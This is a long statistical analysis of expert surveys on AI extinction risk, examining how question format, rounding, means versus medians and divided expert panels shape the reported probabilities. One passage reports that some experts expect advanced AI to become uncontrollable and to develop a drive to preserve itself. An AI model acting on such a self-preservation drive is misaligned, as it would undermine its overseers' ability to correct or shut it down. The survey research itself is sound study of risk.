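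A better test would give half the respondents "extremely bad" as a yes-or-no question and the other half the five categories, with the same example and the same assumption about HLMI in both formats. It could do the same for "extremely good". If a 20% pull towards equal shares were the whole explanation, the mean for "extremely good" would rise from 23% to about 29% in the yes-or-no format. If people give high answers to the extinction question because extinction frightens them, there is no reason to expect that rise.

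### Unpacking

Describing an event in more detail can also raise its probability in people's minds. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler called this the unpacking effect in *Support Theory* (1994). Their theory starts from the idea that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If s(A) is the support for one description and s(B) the support for the alternative, the judged probability of A is

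P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Splitting an outcome into parts tends to increase the total probability people give it, because the parts remind them of possibilities they had overlooked or make the possibilities more vivid.

In one study, Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. On average, the students gave 58% to natural causes as a single item. Their averages for heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" were 22%, 18% and 33%, for a total of 73%. They gave unnatural causes an average of 32% as a single item, but their averages for accidents, homicide and "other unnatural causes" added up to 53%.

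In ESPAI, unpacking would push the numbers in the same direction as partition dependence. The five-category question lists four alternatives to an extremely bad outcome, and each gets some support of its own. The direct question describes the disaster in more detail and lists no alternatives. Under the formula, a respondent who gave 16.2% to the direct question and 9% to "extremely bad" might simply have found the alternatives about twice as convincing once the survey listed them.

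Which answer to prefer depends on the cause, however. If people lean towards equal shares because they have little idea of the answer, both formats exaggerate small probabilities, and the five-category mean is probably nearer to what they believe. If they forget about good futures until a list reminds them, the five-category answer is again the better one. But if they forget how disaster might happen until a question describes it, the direct question may bring out a considered belief that the label "extremely bad" didn't. ESPAI's averages can't show which of these is happening.

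### Round numbers and "fifty-fifty"

People rarely give a probability of 7% and instead round to 5% or 10%. Survey researchers call this clustering on round numbers "heaping". It barely changes the mean when rounding up and rounding down cancel out. For example, if ten people all believe 7%, and six write 5% while four write 10%, the mean is still 7%.

Heaping affects a median more than a mean, because a median can jump from one round number to the next. On the direct question, the median was 5% and 47% of respondents answered 10% or more. On a version that mentions human inability to control AI, the median was 10% and 51% answered 10% or more. As thezvi explains, this small difference in share was enough to double the median. He suggests that the "real" median is nearer 8%.

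The same thing partly explains why the conflict between 9% and 16.2% doesn't appear in the medians, which are both 5%. On the five-category question, 42% of respondents put less than 5% on "extremely bad" and 38% put at least 10%. The median falls well inside the remaining 20%, most of whom presumably wrote exactly 5%. On the direct question, the median would have been 10% if just three percentage points more of the respondents had answered 10% or higher.

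Some people answer 50% to mean that they have no idea. When surveys ask for a number from 0 to 100, many more people tend to answer 50 than the numbers on either side of it. In *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999), Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that some of these extra answers are the phrase "fifty-fifty" written as a number, and don't express a belief that the event has an even chance of happening.

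A few such answers have a large effect on the mean of a small probability. Suppose 90 out of 100 respondents believe the risk is 5% and answer 5%, and the other 10 have no idea and answer 50%. The mean is 9.5%, although nobody who has an opinion puts the risk above 5%. In the five-category format, the same 10 people would probably put 20% on each category, and the mean for "extremely bad" would be 6.5%. The median would be 5% in both formats.

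To raise the mean from 9% to 16.2% in this way, almost 18% of respondents would have to write 50% because they had no idea, which seems too many. On the direct question, the median was 5% and the middle half of the answers spanned 19 points, so at most a quarter of respondents answered above 24%. About seven in ten of those people would have to have written 50% for this reason. This habit more likely explains only part of the gap.

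Grace and colleagues have made the anonymised answers public, so anyone can count how many are 50%. The count alone won't reveal which of those answers mean "I don't know", but researchers could find out by asking everyone who answers 50% a follow-up question. Answers of 0% and 100% need checking too. When the researchers asked how much slower AI progress would have been with half as much funding, computing progress or other inputs, they found more of these answers than they expected and suspected that some people had misunderstood the question.

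### The three direct extinction questions

The three versions of the direct question differ by only a few words. The general version asks about "future AI advances" causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The loss-of-control version asks about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same result. The third version adds a 100-year time limit to the general one. Their 2023 results are below, with those of the five-category question for comparison.

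| Question | Answers | Mean | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" in the five-category question | 2,704 | 9% | 5% | 38% |

The 100-year version has a lower mean than the general one, as it should. The loss-of-control version should also have a lower mean, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. For example, people could use an AI that follows their instructions to build weapons that kill everyone. But the loss-of-control mean is about three points higher than the general one, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce in samples of this size. In 2022, the loss-of-control version also had a higher mean (20.5% versus 15.7%) and median (10% versus 5%).

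thezvi asks whether this is the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed story more likely than a broader one that includes it. In the best-known example, from a 1983 paper by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about an outspoken woman named Linda who cares deeply about social justice. Most of them judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. In ESPAI, each person saw only one version of the direct question, so no individual made this mistake openly. It appears only when someone compares the averages of the groups.

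Naming a mechanism may have raised the answers by making disaster easier to imagine, consistent with the unpacking effect. Some respondents may also have misread the question as asking how likely extinction would be if humans could not control AI. That probability can reasonably be higher than the general probability of extinction.

The reversal weakens an argument Grace makes in the AI Impacts FAQ. She reasons that if people put 5% on extinction within 100 years, or on one particular route to it, the group must put at least 5% on extinction from AI by any route at any time. By the same reasoning, the 10% median for loss of control implies a median of at least 10% for the general question, but the people who answered that question gave a median of 5%. The medians exaggerate the mismatch because they jump between round numbers. Still, Grace's inference holds only if people would answer the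 different versions of the question consistently, and the means suggest that they would not.

A more recent survey shows how much a list of answer options could matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) put the general question to the audience of a talk by Nate Soares, who argues that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Kestin and Soares replaced the blank space with seven options, from "Under 5%" to "Above 95%", and added the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The mean answer before the talk was 50.5% among the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after it.

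Kestin and Soares calculated that mean by replacing each option with its midpoint. A person who would have written 5% on ESPAI's form has to choose "5–20%", and counts as 12.5%. Random choices among the seven options would average 50%. Kestin and Soares list the options as one possible reason their figures are so much higher than ESPAI's, along with the added assumption, the passage of more than two years and an audience that had chosen to attend a talk about extinction. The audience and the assumption probably matter most, but the survey used only one format, so the effect of the options is unknown.

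### Examples of rare events

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, reports a much larger change. It describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records on past forecasting questions) estimated the chances of global disasters. The researchers also surveyed college graduates outside the tournament. Some of these graduates first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their estimates in the form "1 in X".

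The graduates' estimates of the extinction risk from AI were lower than those from the ordinary format by a factor of almost a million, according to Grace and colleagues. That is about the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million. A change this large can't come from small adjustments to a settled belief. Most of the graduates probably had no number in mind and chose one from the range the question suggested.

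The experiment changed both the examples and the answer format, and readers disagreed about which mattered in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One thought the examples would have more influence. Another expected "1 in X" to lower the numbers even with few examples, because people mostly see odds used for very unlikely events, such as winning the lottery. A reader proposed separating the effects by showing one group rare events as percentages, such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and another group common events as odds, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

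The "1 in X" format has its own problems. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. It suggests describing very small risks as a number of cases in a fixed group, such as 3 in every 100,000 people, since percentages below 1% need decimals. This advice is about people reading risks, but someone choosing X could make a similar mistake, so a very low answer in this format is not necessarily closer to what the person believes.

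An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected the effect to be smaller among experts, most of whom already had views, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. Another reader pointed out that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If the format lowered experts' answers by four orders of magnitude instead of six, 5% would become 1 in 200,000.

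In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that ESPAI's 5% stands for a much smaller probability. Someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1%. Many other respondents gave 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if they too were trying to report tiny probabilities. She adds that if thinking about rare events reliably lowered people's estimates, those who had thought most about the subject should give the lowest ones. But on the direct extinction questions of 2023, the median was 9% among respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the issue, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it.

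Her point about whole numbers is evidence against the idea that respondents know the risk is tiny and enter it badly. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that they have no number in mind until the question prompts one, because then there is no tiny estimate to round. The comparison of people by how much they had thought about AI is better evidence, although some may have thought about it because they were worried. Grace and colleagues write that a similar effect "might apply" to their participants, but that expertise and quantitative training may make them less susceptible.

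Grace also notes that, to her knowledge, researchers have observed the effect only once, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more reliable. She wrote this after the peer-reviewed account of ESPAI appeared in October 2025, more than two years after the experiment was published. The institute's employee had mentioned in 2023 an ongoing project on forecasting low probabilities. Until somebody repeats the experiment with AI researchers, its relevance to ESPAI is uncertain.

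If respondents who write 5% mean something close to zero, the median would be meaningless, but the mean would change surprisingly little. On the general extinction question, 53% of respondents answered below 10%, nearly all of them presumably with 5% or less. Together they contribute at most about 2.7 points to the mean, so replacing all their answers with zero would leave it at 13.5% or more. To lower the mean substantially, the examples would also have to lower the answers of people who gave 10%, 30% or 50%.

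### Whether the questions promote the risk

Some AI researchers object to the questions themselves. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues that asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI poses such a threat. He declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He also objected to questions that tell respondents to assume HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts. He said almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

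The experiments on unpacking and partition dependence give this criticism some support. A question that mentions a single disaster directs attention to it, and respondents have to think of the alternatives themselves. ESPAI's direct questions produced higher means than the question with five categories. The criticism applies less well to the five-category question, which also lists good outcomes, yet respondents still put 9% on "extremely bad" on average. The assumption about HLMI is also reasonable as long as readers remember it, because a person can think HLMI unlikely and still have a view on what it would do.

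Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained to Scientific American that it invites speculation about extinction without specifying how extinction would happen. A question that described a mechanism would be easier to answer thoughtfully, but it might not produce lower numbers. Of the three versions of the question, the one about loss of control comes closest to describing a mechanism, and its answers had the highest mean and median.

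Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. That is a good reason to ask about extinction, but it doesn't settle which wording or format to use. Dietterich's other complaint is harder to answer. He doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and the survey does not require them to back up their predictions. Grace and colleagues estimated that the whole 2023 survey took a median of 16 minutes, which leaves little time to work out a probability of extinction. A number that someone produces in a minute or two is likely to depend heavily on the question's wording and format.

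## What a few high answers do to the mean

Even if experts agree on what "extremely bad" covers and report exactly what they believe, their mean can be far from what most of them think. Suppose ten researchers give these probabilities of an extremely bad outcome:

0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 40%, 80%

The ten answers add up to 159, so the mean is 15.9%. The median is 5%, because the fifth and sixth answers are both 5%. Eight of the researchers answered below the mean, and their answers average 4.9%. The other two, who answered 40% and 80%, account for 120 of the 159 points, or about three quarters of the mean.

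This distribution is skewed, with most answers bunched at one end and a few far away at the other. Changing a single answer can affect the mean and the median very differently.

| Change | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 5% |
| The 80% becomes 20% | 9.9% | 5% |
| The person who meant 0% types 50 by mistake | 20.9% | 7.5% |

When the 80% becomes 20%, the mean falls by more than a third, even though the other nine people's beliefs haven't changed. A newspaper reporting the mean would say that researchers had become much less worried. The typing error adds five points to the mean. It also moves the median, because an answer that belonged below the middle is now above it, but mistakenly typing 100 rather than 50 would have moved the median no further.

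A single answer can move the mean a lot only in a small group. Probabilities can't go above 100%, so one person in a group of ten can shift the mean by at most ten percentage points, and one person among 1,321 can shift it by less than 0.08 points. In a survey as large as ESPAI, the mean can be far above the median only if a sizeable minority gives high answers.

### The answers from 2023 and 2024

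The real answers look much like the invented ones. The 1,321 answers to the general extinction question of 2023 had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of them ran from 0% to 70%, and Kauk gives a standard deviation of 23 points. The standard deviation measures how far answers tend to lie from the mean. On a bell curve, about two thirds of answers are within one standard deviation of the mean. Here that range would start at about −7%, which isn't a possible probability, so "16% plus or minus 23" describes the answers poorly.

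These figures also limit how much of the mean can come from the top tenth of respondents. The highest twentieth answered 70% or more, so they contribute between 3.5 and 5 of the 16.2 points. The next twentieth answered at most 70%, so they contribute at most 3.5 points. Together, they contribute at most 8.5 points, just over half of the mean. They must also contribute more than a third, because otherwise the answers would be too close together for a standard deviation of 23. Readers can calculate the exact share from the public data, using the open-source code that AI Impacts released with its reanalysis of the survey in December 2024.

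At least about 66 people answered 70% or higher, and more than 13 people would have to switch from 100% to 0% to lower the mean by one percentage point, so the 16.2% was not produced by a few unusual respondents.

The gap between mean and median depends on the shape of the distribution, so a worried group's mean isn't necessarily far from its median. The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed was far more worried than the AI researchers, but its high and low answers roughly balanced, so its mean of 50.5% was close to the median answer, the "40–60%" option.

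Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10% for the general question in the December 2024 survey. The commentator Richard Hanania reports the quartiles, which divide the answers into four equal groups, as 1%, 10% and 25%. The upper quartile is consistent with Portfolio's report that 26% of the 1,489 people who answered any of the three direct extinction questions gave at least 25%.

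If those quartiles are right, the lowest quarter of respondents answered at most 1%, the next quarter at most 10% and the third at most 25%. Together, these three quarters contribute at most 9 percentage points to the mean. The top quarter contributes the rest, which is at least half of the mean.

### Mistakes near zero

Someone who believes the risk is 1% can understate it by at most one percentage point but overstate it by up to 99. So when most beliefs are close to zero, careless answers tend to raise the mean. According to AI Impacts, a quarter of respondents in 2022 put "extremely bad" at 0%. If any of them had made a mistake, their answer could only have been higher.

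Random numbers between 0 and 100 average 50, so people who answer at random raise a low mean in the same way as people who write 50% because they have no idea. If the true mean is 5% and one person in fifty answers at random, the reported mean is 5.9%. Random answers don't change a true mean of 50%, because they are as likely to be too low as too high.

Mistakes can also lower the mean. A researcher who believes 40% might type 4, or might type 0.4, which would be read as 0.4%. But only people whose real estimate is fairly high can make a large mistake in this direction, and there are fewer of them.

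Random answers are unlikely to explain much of the 2023 result. A quarter of the respondents would have to answer at random to raise the mean from 5% to 16.2%, which is hard to believe of published researchers. If one in fifty did, the mean of everyone else's answers would still be about 15.5%.

Grace and colleagues removed only two answers to the direct extinction questions in 2023, because they were below 0 or above 100. That check can't detect a typo such as 50 instead of 5. When respondents answered a numerical question with something like "<20", the researchers counted it as 20. This can only overstate a belief, although it probably happened too rarely to matter.

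The five-category question was better protected against typing errors because its form did not accept invalid answers. Someone who typed an extra zero would presumably have noticed that the total was no longer 100%. This could explain a little of the gap between its mean and the direct question's.

### The standard error

Grace and colleagues chart the mean answers to the extinction questions with error bars that show the standard error. This is a measure of how much the mean would typically vary if the organisers drew another random sample of the same size from the same population. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers:

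23.0 / √1,321 = 0.63 points

If the people who responded are like those who didn't, the mean for all researchers is probably between 15% and 17.5%. The standard error shrinks as more people respond, however much they disagree, so this narrow range doesn't show that most researchers answered about 16%. With a hundred times as many respondents and the same spread of views, the standard error would be 0.06 points, and one in twenty respondents would still have answered 70% or more.

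Grace and colleagues give a similar warning about their forecasts of when HLMI will arrive. The confidence interval around the combined forecast is narrower in 2023 than in 2022. They explain that the larger sample made them more certain of the average view, and that the respondents' predictions had not converged.

In Kauk's comparison of people with AI systems, most of the AI systems' answers were close to their mean. He put the general extinction question to 241 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Their answers had a mean of 10.2%, a median of 10% and a standard deviation of 4.6 points, and the middle 90% ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. The standard error is 0.3 points. The researchers' standard error is also well under one point, even though most of their answers were not close to their mean.

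### What the median leaves out

The median is the better guide to what a typical respondent believes. Zhang and colleagues used medians to combine forecasts of HLMI because they are less sensitive to outliers and less likely to compress a forecast towards the middle of the scale. Medians are also hard to manipulate. A researcher who believes 20% but answers 100% to attract attention raises the mean without moving a median of 5%.

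The median does not depend on how far above it the high answers are. Suppose everyone who answered above 10% on the general question in 2023 had answered exactly 10%. The median would still be 5%, but the mean would fall from 16.2% to no more than 7.5%.

Similarly, between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who put at least 10% on "extremely bad" fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell by five points. The median did not change, so anyone comparing only the medians would have missed this drop in concern.

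Heaping can also make the median exaggerate a change. On the general extinction question, the median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the mean rose by only about two points. A headline saying that researchers now think AI is twice as dangerous would be accurate about the median but would overstate how much opinion had changed.

### Why the medians don't add up to 100%

The five means always total 100%, as a short calculation shows. Write pᵢₖ for the percentage that respondent i gives to category k. Adding the means of all the categories gives

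Σₖ (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ pᵢₖ = (1/n) × n × 100% = 100%

The mean probabilities for all the categories add up to 100% because the order of addition makes no difference. An analyst could add up each person's answers first, which gives 100% every time, and then average over people. This doesn't work for medians, because respondents have to be ranked separately for each category to find the middle answer.

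Suppose, as an extreme case, that five researchers each expect a different one of the five outcomes, and each puts 80% on that outcome and 5% on each of the others. The mean for every category is 20%, so the means total 100%, but the median is 5%, so the medians total only 25%. The missing 75 percentage points come from the 80% answers, which raise each category's mean but not its median.

Medians can also total more than 100%. If three people each rule out a different one of three outcomes and give 50% to each of the other two, every outcome's median is 50% and the medians total 150%.

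In the surveys of AI researchers, the medians total less than 100% because in each category a minority gives a high answer, which raises the mean above the median. In 2022 the mean exceeded the median by 14 points for "extremely good", 6 for "on balance good", 3 for "more or less neutral", 7 for "on balance bad" and 9 for "extremely bad". These gaps add up to 39 points, the difference between the means' total of 99% (after rounding) and the medians' total of 60%. In 2023 the gaps were smaller and added up to 25 points.

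An analyst can make the medians add up to 100% by dividing each one by their total. The 2023 medians total 75%, so the 5% for "extremely bad" becomes 6.7%.

| Outcome | 2022 median | 2022 rescaled | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 rescaled | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 16.7% | 24% | 10% | 13.3% | 23% |
| On balance good | 20% | 33.3% | 26% | 25% | 33.3% | 29% |
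| More or less neutral | 15% | 25% | 18% | 20% | 26.7% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 16.7% | 17% | 15% | 20% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 8.3% | 14% | 5% | 6.7% | 9% |

Rescaling puts the missing probability in the wrong categories, even though the rescaled numbers look like a set of probabilities. Most of it goes to the moderate categories, because they have the highest medians. In 2022, the two extreme categories account for 23 of the 39 missing points, but rescaling gives them only 10.

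Rescaling can also change a category's figure when the answers for that category haven't changed. The rescaled figure for "extremely bad" fell from 8.3% to 6.7% between 2022 and 2023 because the medians for three other categories rose, while its own median stayed at 5%. The mean for "extremely bad" also fell that year, but the rescaled figure would have fallen even if nobody had changed their answer for that category.

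Rescaling medians to total 100% can also create a difference between groups. Grace and colleagues report a median of 5% for "extremely bad" among both industry and academic researchers in 2023. The medians for the five outcomes total 82.75% for industry and 75% for academia, so rescaling raises the 5% to 6% for industry and 6.7% for academia.

For the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues calculated an average score of 0.59 for the impact of HLMI, where 1 is "on balance good" and 0 is neutral. If "extremely good" counts as 2 and the bad categories as −1 and −2, the rescaled medians give 0.71, which makes the researchers look more optimistic than their own answers do.

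### Whether to keep the high answers

Removing the highest answers would bring the mean closer to what most respondents think, but someone has to justify the removal. Suppose ten engineers inspect a bridge. Nine of them put the chance that it will collapse this year at 1%. The tenth has found a crack and puts it at 80%. The median is 1% and the mean is 8.9%, and neither is a good guide to whether the bridge should stay open. Even the mean is probably much too low if the other nine missed the crack, but it is too high if they examined the crack and found that it was only in the paint.

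The engineers can discuss their estimates, but ESPAI's respondents give numbers without reasons. An analyst who discards an answer of 80% from the survey therefore judges it wrong without hearing the argument for it, and the mean of the remaining answers will partly reflect the analyst's own view of the risk.

An answer as high as 50% can come from someone who knows the field well and means it. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research filmed with current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and many work on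 safety, so the interviews don't measure how common such views are.

It is less clear whether high answers generally come from people who have thought more. On the direct extinction questions, those who had thought a lot about the issue gave a higher median. On the five-category question, the published figures conflict. Grace and colleagues report in one table that 71% of the people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impact of such machines put more than 10% on "extremely bad", but in another they give a median of 5% for the people who had thought more. These appear to be the same people. If they are, at least one figure must be wrong, because a group's median is above 10% whenever more than half its members answer above 10%.

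Answers of 0% deserve the same scrutiny as answers of 80%. Taken literally, 0% means that the outcome is impossible, which is a stronger claim than 80%, since 80% leaves a one in five chance that the outcome won't happen. But removing the 0% from the ten invented answers only raises the mean from 15.9% to 17.7%, while removing the 80% lowers it to 8.8%. A trimmed mean, which removes the same number of answers from each end, would therefore be lower than the ordinary mean for a set like this one.

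Grace and colleagues removed extinction answers only if they were impossible as probabilities, and kept the rest however high they were. Some typing errors probably remained in the data, but the researchers did not have to decide which beliefs were reasonable.

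## Divided experts and the make-up of the sample

High answers may come from a separate group of experts who see the whole subject differently, and the mean can then be far from every expert's answer. Suppose 80 out of 100 researchers give an extremely bad outcome a probability of 2% and the other 20 give it 60%. The median is 2%, while the mean is 13.6%, more than 11 percentage points from anyone's answer.

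If a share s of the researchers answer 60% and the rest answer 2%, then

mean = 2% × (1 − s) + 60% × s

In a panel of 100 researchers who each answer either 2% or 60%, every researcher who moves from 2% to 60% raises the mean by 0.58 percentage points. The median stays at 2% while fewer than half of them answer 60%, and jumps to 60% once more than half do.

| Share answering 2% | Share answering 60% | Mean | Median |
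|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 13.6% | 2% |
| 70% | 30% | 19.4% | 2% |
| 51% | 49% | 30.4% | 2% |
| 49% | 51% | 31.6% | 60% |

Two samples from an evenly divided profession could have medians of 2% and 60% by chance alone, while their means hardly differed. The mean is more stable in this case, although it still matches no expert's opinion.

The mean can also favour a decision that most of the panel opposes. Suppose a safety measure is worthwhile only if the risk is above 10%. 80 of the first 100 researchers should reject it based on their own estimates, but a government that relied on the mean of 13.6% would adopt it. That may be the right decision, because the other 20 may have seen something that the 80 missed. But the government couldn't claim that most experts consider the risk high enough to justify the measure.

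### Uncertainty within people and disagreement between them

A mean of 10% could come from ten people who each give the outcome a 10% chance, or from nine who are certain it won't happen and one who is certain it will. The mean alone doesn't show whether the experts share the same uncertainty or are certain but disagree.

A standard formula separates the two. Statisticians measure uncertainty about a yes-or-no event by its variance, p(1 − p), which is zero when the probability p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is 0.5. If pᵢ is the probability that respondent i gives and p̄ is the mean, then

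p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)²

The left side is the uncertainty of someone who adopts the mean as their own probability. The first term on the right is the average of each person's own uncertainty, and the second is the disagreement between people. The two sides are equal because the first term is p̄ minus the average of the squared probabilities, and the second is that average minus p̄².

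| Panel | Mean | Total | Within people | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people answer 10% | 10% | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Nine answer 0%, one answers 100% | 10% | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 80 answer 2%, 20 answer 60% | 13.6% | 0.118 | 0.064 | 0.054 |
| ESPAI 2023, general extinction question | 16.2% | 0.136 | 0.083 | 0.053 |

The last row is calculated from the published mean and the standard deviation of 23 points. Disagreement makes up about 39% of the total, or somewhat less if some of the spread comes from careless answers. Among the language models that Kauk asked the same question, it makes up about 2%.

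When experts disagree, bringing them together might help, because some may have information or arguments that the others lack. Asking more experts will achieve little if they all share the same uncertainty.

Most AI researchers are unsure themselves. On the five-category question in 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both "extremely good" and "extremely bad". Good outcomes seemed more likely than bad ones to 68%, but 48% of these optimists put at least 5% on "extremely bad". Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% put at least 5% on "extremely good".

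These figures rule out a profession made up entirely of people certain of opposite futures, but they are consistent with the two groups in the earlier example. A person who puts 2% on "extremely bad" and a person who puts 60% on it could both be among the 64%.

### Panels with a real division

In a well-known example from climate economics, William Nordhaus published a survey in 1994 of 19 experts on how much climate change would damage the world economy. Ten were economists, four were other social scientists, and five were natural scientists or engineers. For 3°C of warming by 2090, the mean of their best guesses was a loss of 3.6% of world output, and the median was 1.9%. The natural scientists' estimates were 20 to 30 times as high as those of the mainstream economists.

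With a gap that wide, the average depends heavily on whom the organiser invites. Suppose every economist expects a loss of 0.5% and every natural scientist expects 12%. A panel of ten economists and five natural scientists has a mean of 4.3%, while a panel of five economists and ten natural scientists has a mean of 8.2%, even though each group's estimate is the same in both.

Experts on catastrophic risk are divided in a similar way. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, Karger and colleagues asked participants for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues list each group's median with a 95% confidence interval.

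| Group | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

The table covers 88 superforecasters, 59 experts in AI, nuclear or biological risk, and 15 experts in existential risk generally. The expert groups are small, so their medians are imprecise, and the interval for AI experts slightly overlaps the one for superforecasters. Still, the estimated median for AI experts is about eight times the one for superforecasters. If everyone gave their own group's median, a panel of 80 superforecasters and 20 AI experts would have a mean of 0.9%, while a panel of 20 superforecasters and 80 AI experts would have a mean of 2.5%.

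Lack of contact doesn't explain the gap, because the participants spent months exchanging arguments. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments, yet neither side changed the other's views much.

The Forecasting Research Institute then ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. After weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Both medians had moved only slightly. If everyone had given their own group's median, the mean would have been about 10%. That is close to ESPAI's 9% for "extremely bad", but it is half the worried group's median and more than 80 times the sceptics'.

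The two groups were much closer when the question covered a longer period and defined disaster more broadly. The sceptics gave about a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction or a severe decline in population or well-being over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave about 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon a disaster might come and how bad it would be. ESPAI's five-category question sets no date, so someone who doubts that AI will cause a disaster this century could answer with either a tiny probability or a fairly large one.

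The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so the project can't show how many AI experts are on each side. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) used a broader sample. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field e-mailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and received 111 responses. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

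Field concludes that AI experts fall into two clusters. Experts in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that "we can always just turn off" an AI that misbehaves, and that people overstate the risk of catastrophe. Experts in the second see AI as an agent that humans may not be able to control, and expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

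The evidence for two clusters is weaker than this description suggests. Field inferred them from correlations of 0.25 or more between the statements. But the same correlations would appear if experts were spread evenly along a single line from unconcerned to very concerned, without forming groups.

The average ratings don't settle the matter either. Experts' agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks averaged 3.13, with a standard deviation of 1.19. The standard deviation would have been about 1 if half the experts had answered 2 and half had answered 4, and about 1.4 if equal numbers had chosen each point on the scale. The published figure is compatible with two camps, an even spread, or many distributions in between.

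Field's professional groups did differ on the same statement. Academics averaged 3.27, people in industry 3.57, and AI safety researchers 1.57. But every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers also came from a fellowship programme that Field belonged to. Because participants gave no probabilities, the study can't show whether the mean probability for such a mixed group would fall between two clusters.

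### Whether AI researchers form two camps

On the published evidence, ESPAI's answers are widely spread and skewed, but not clearly bimodal. Grace and colleagues describe the views as diverse and report no formal test for two clusters.

Unlike the example with answers of 2% and 60%, the real survey had many answers in between. Portfolio reports that in 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% on the three direct extinction questions and 26% gave at least 25%, so about a quarter answered from 10% up to 25%. Most of the remaining answers were lower, with a long tail of higher ones. This looks more like a cluster at the low end that gradually thins out than two separate groups.

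A smaller second cluster could still exist, for example at 50%. This is hard to tell from a chart of the answers, because heaping on round numbers will produce peaks at 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% even if the underlying beliefs have only one peak.

An analyst could use the public data to run a proper test of whether the answers have more than one peak. Hartigan's dip test, a common choice, measures how far the answers depart from the closest distribution with a single peak. Rounding creates false peaks, so the analyst would have to simulate respondents whose beliefs form a distribution with one peak and who round as people usually do, and check whether the real answers depart further from a single peak than the simulated ones. The analyst could also fit a model with one group and a model with two, and see whether the second fits well enough to justify its extra complexity.

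Whether a survey's answers look bimodal can also depend on the scale. On a percentage scale, the tournament's medians of 0.38% and 3% are less than three points apart and would look like one cluster near zero. On a log-odds scale, which spreads out small probabilities, they would be far apart.

Two groups don't always produce two peaks. If the groups are the same size and their answers follow bell curves with the same spread, the combined chart has two peaks only if the centres are more than two standard deviations apart. It would help to check whether people with high answers also differ from the rest on other questions, such as the timing of HLMI. The case for two camps would be much stronger if an answer to one question predicted a whole set of other views and few people held a mixture.

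### Response rates and the worst case

The mix of experts also depends on who answers. Most of the people contacted for these surveys did not.

| Survey | People contacted | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 549 | 170 | 31% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
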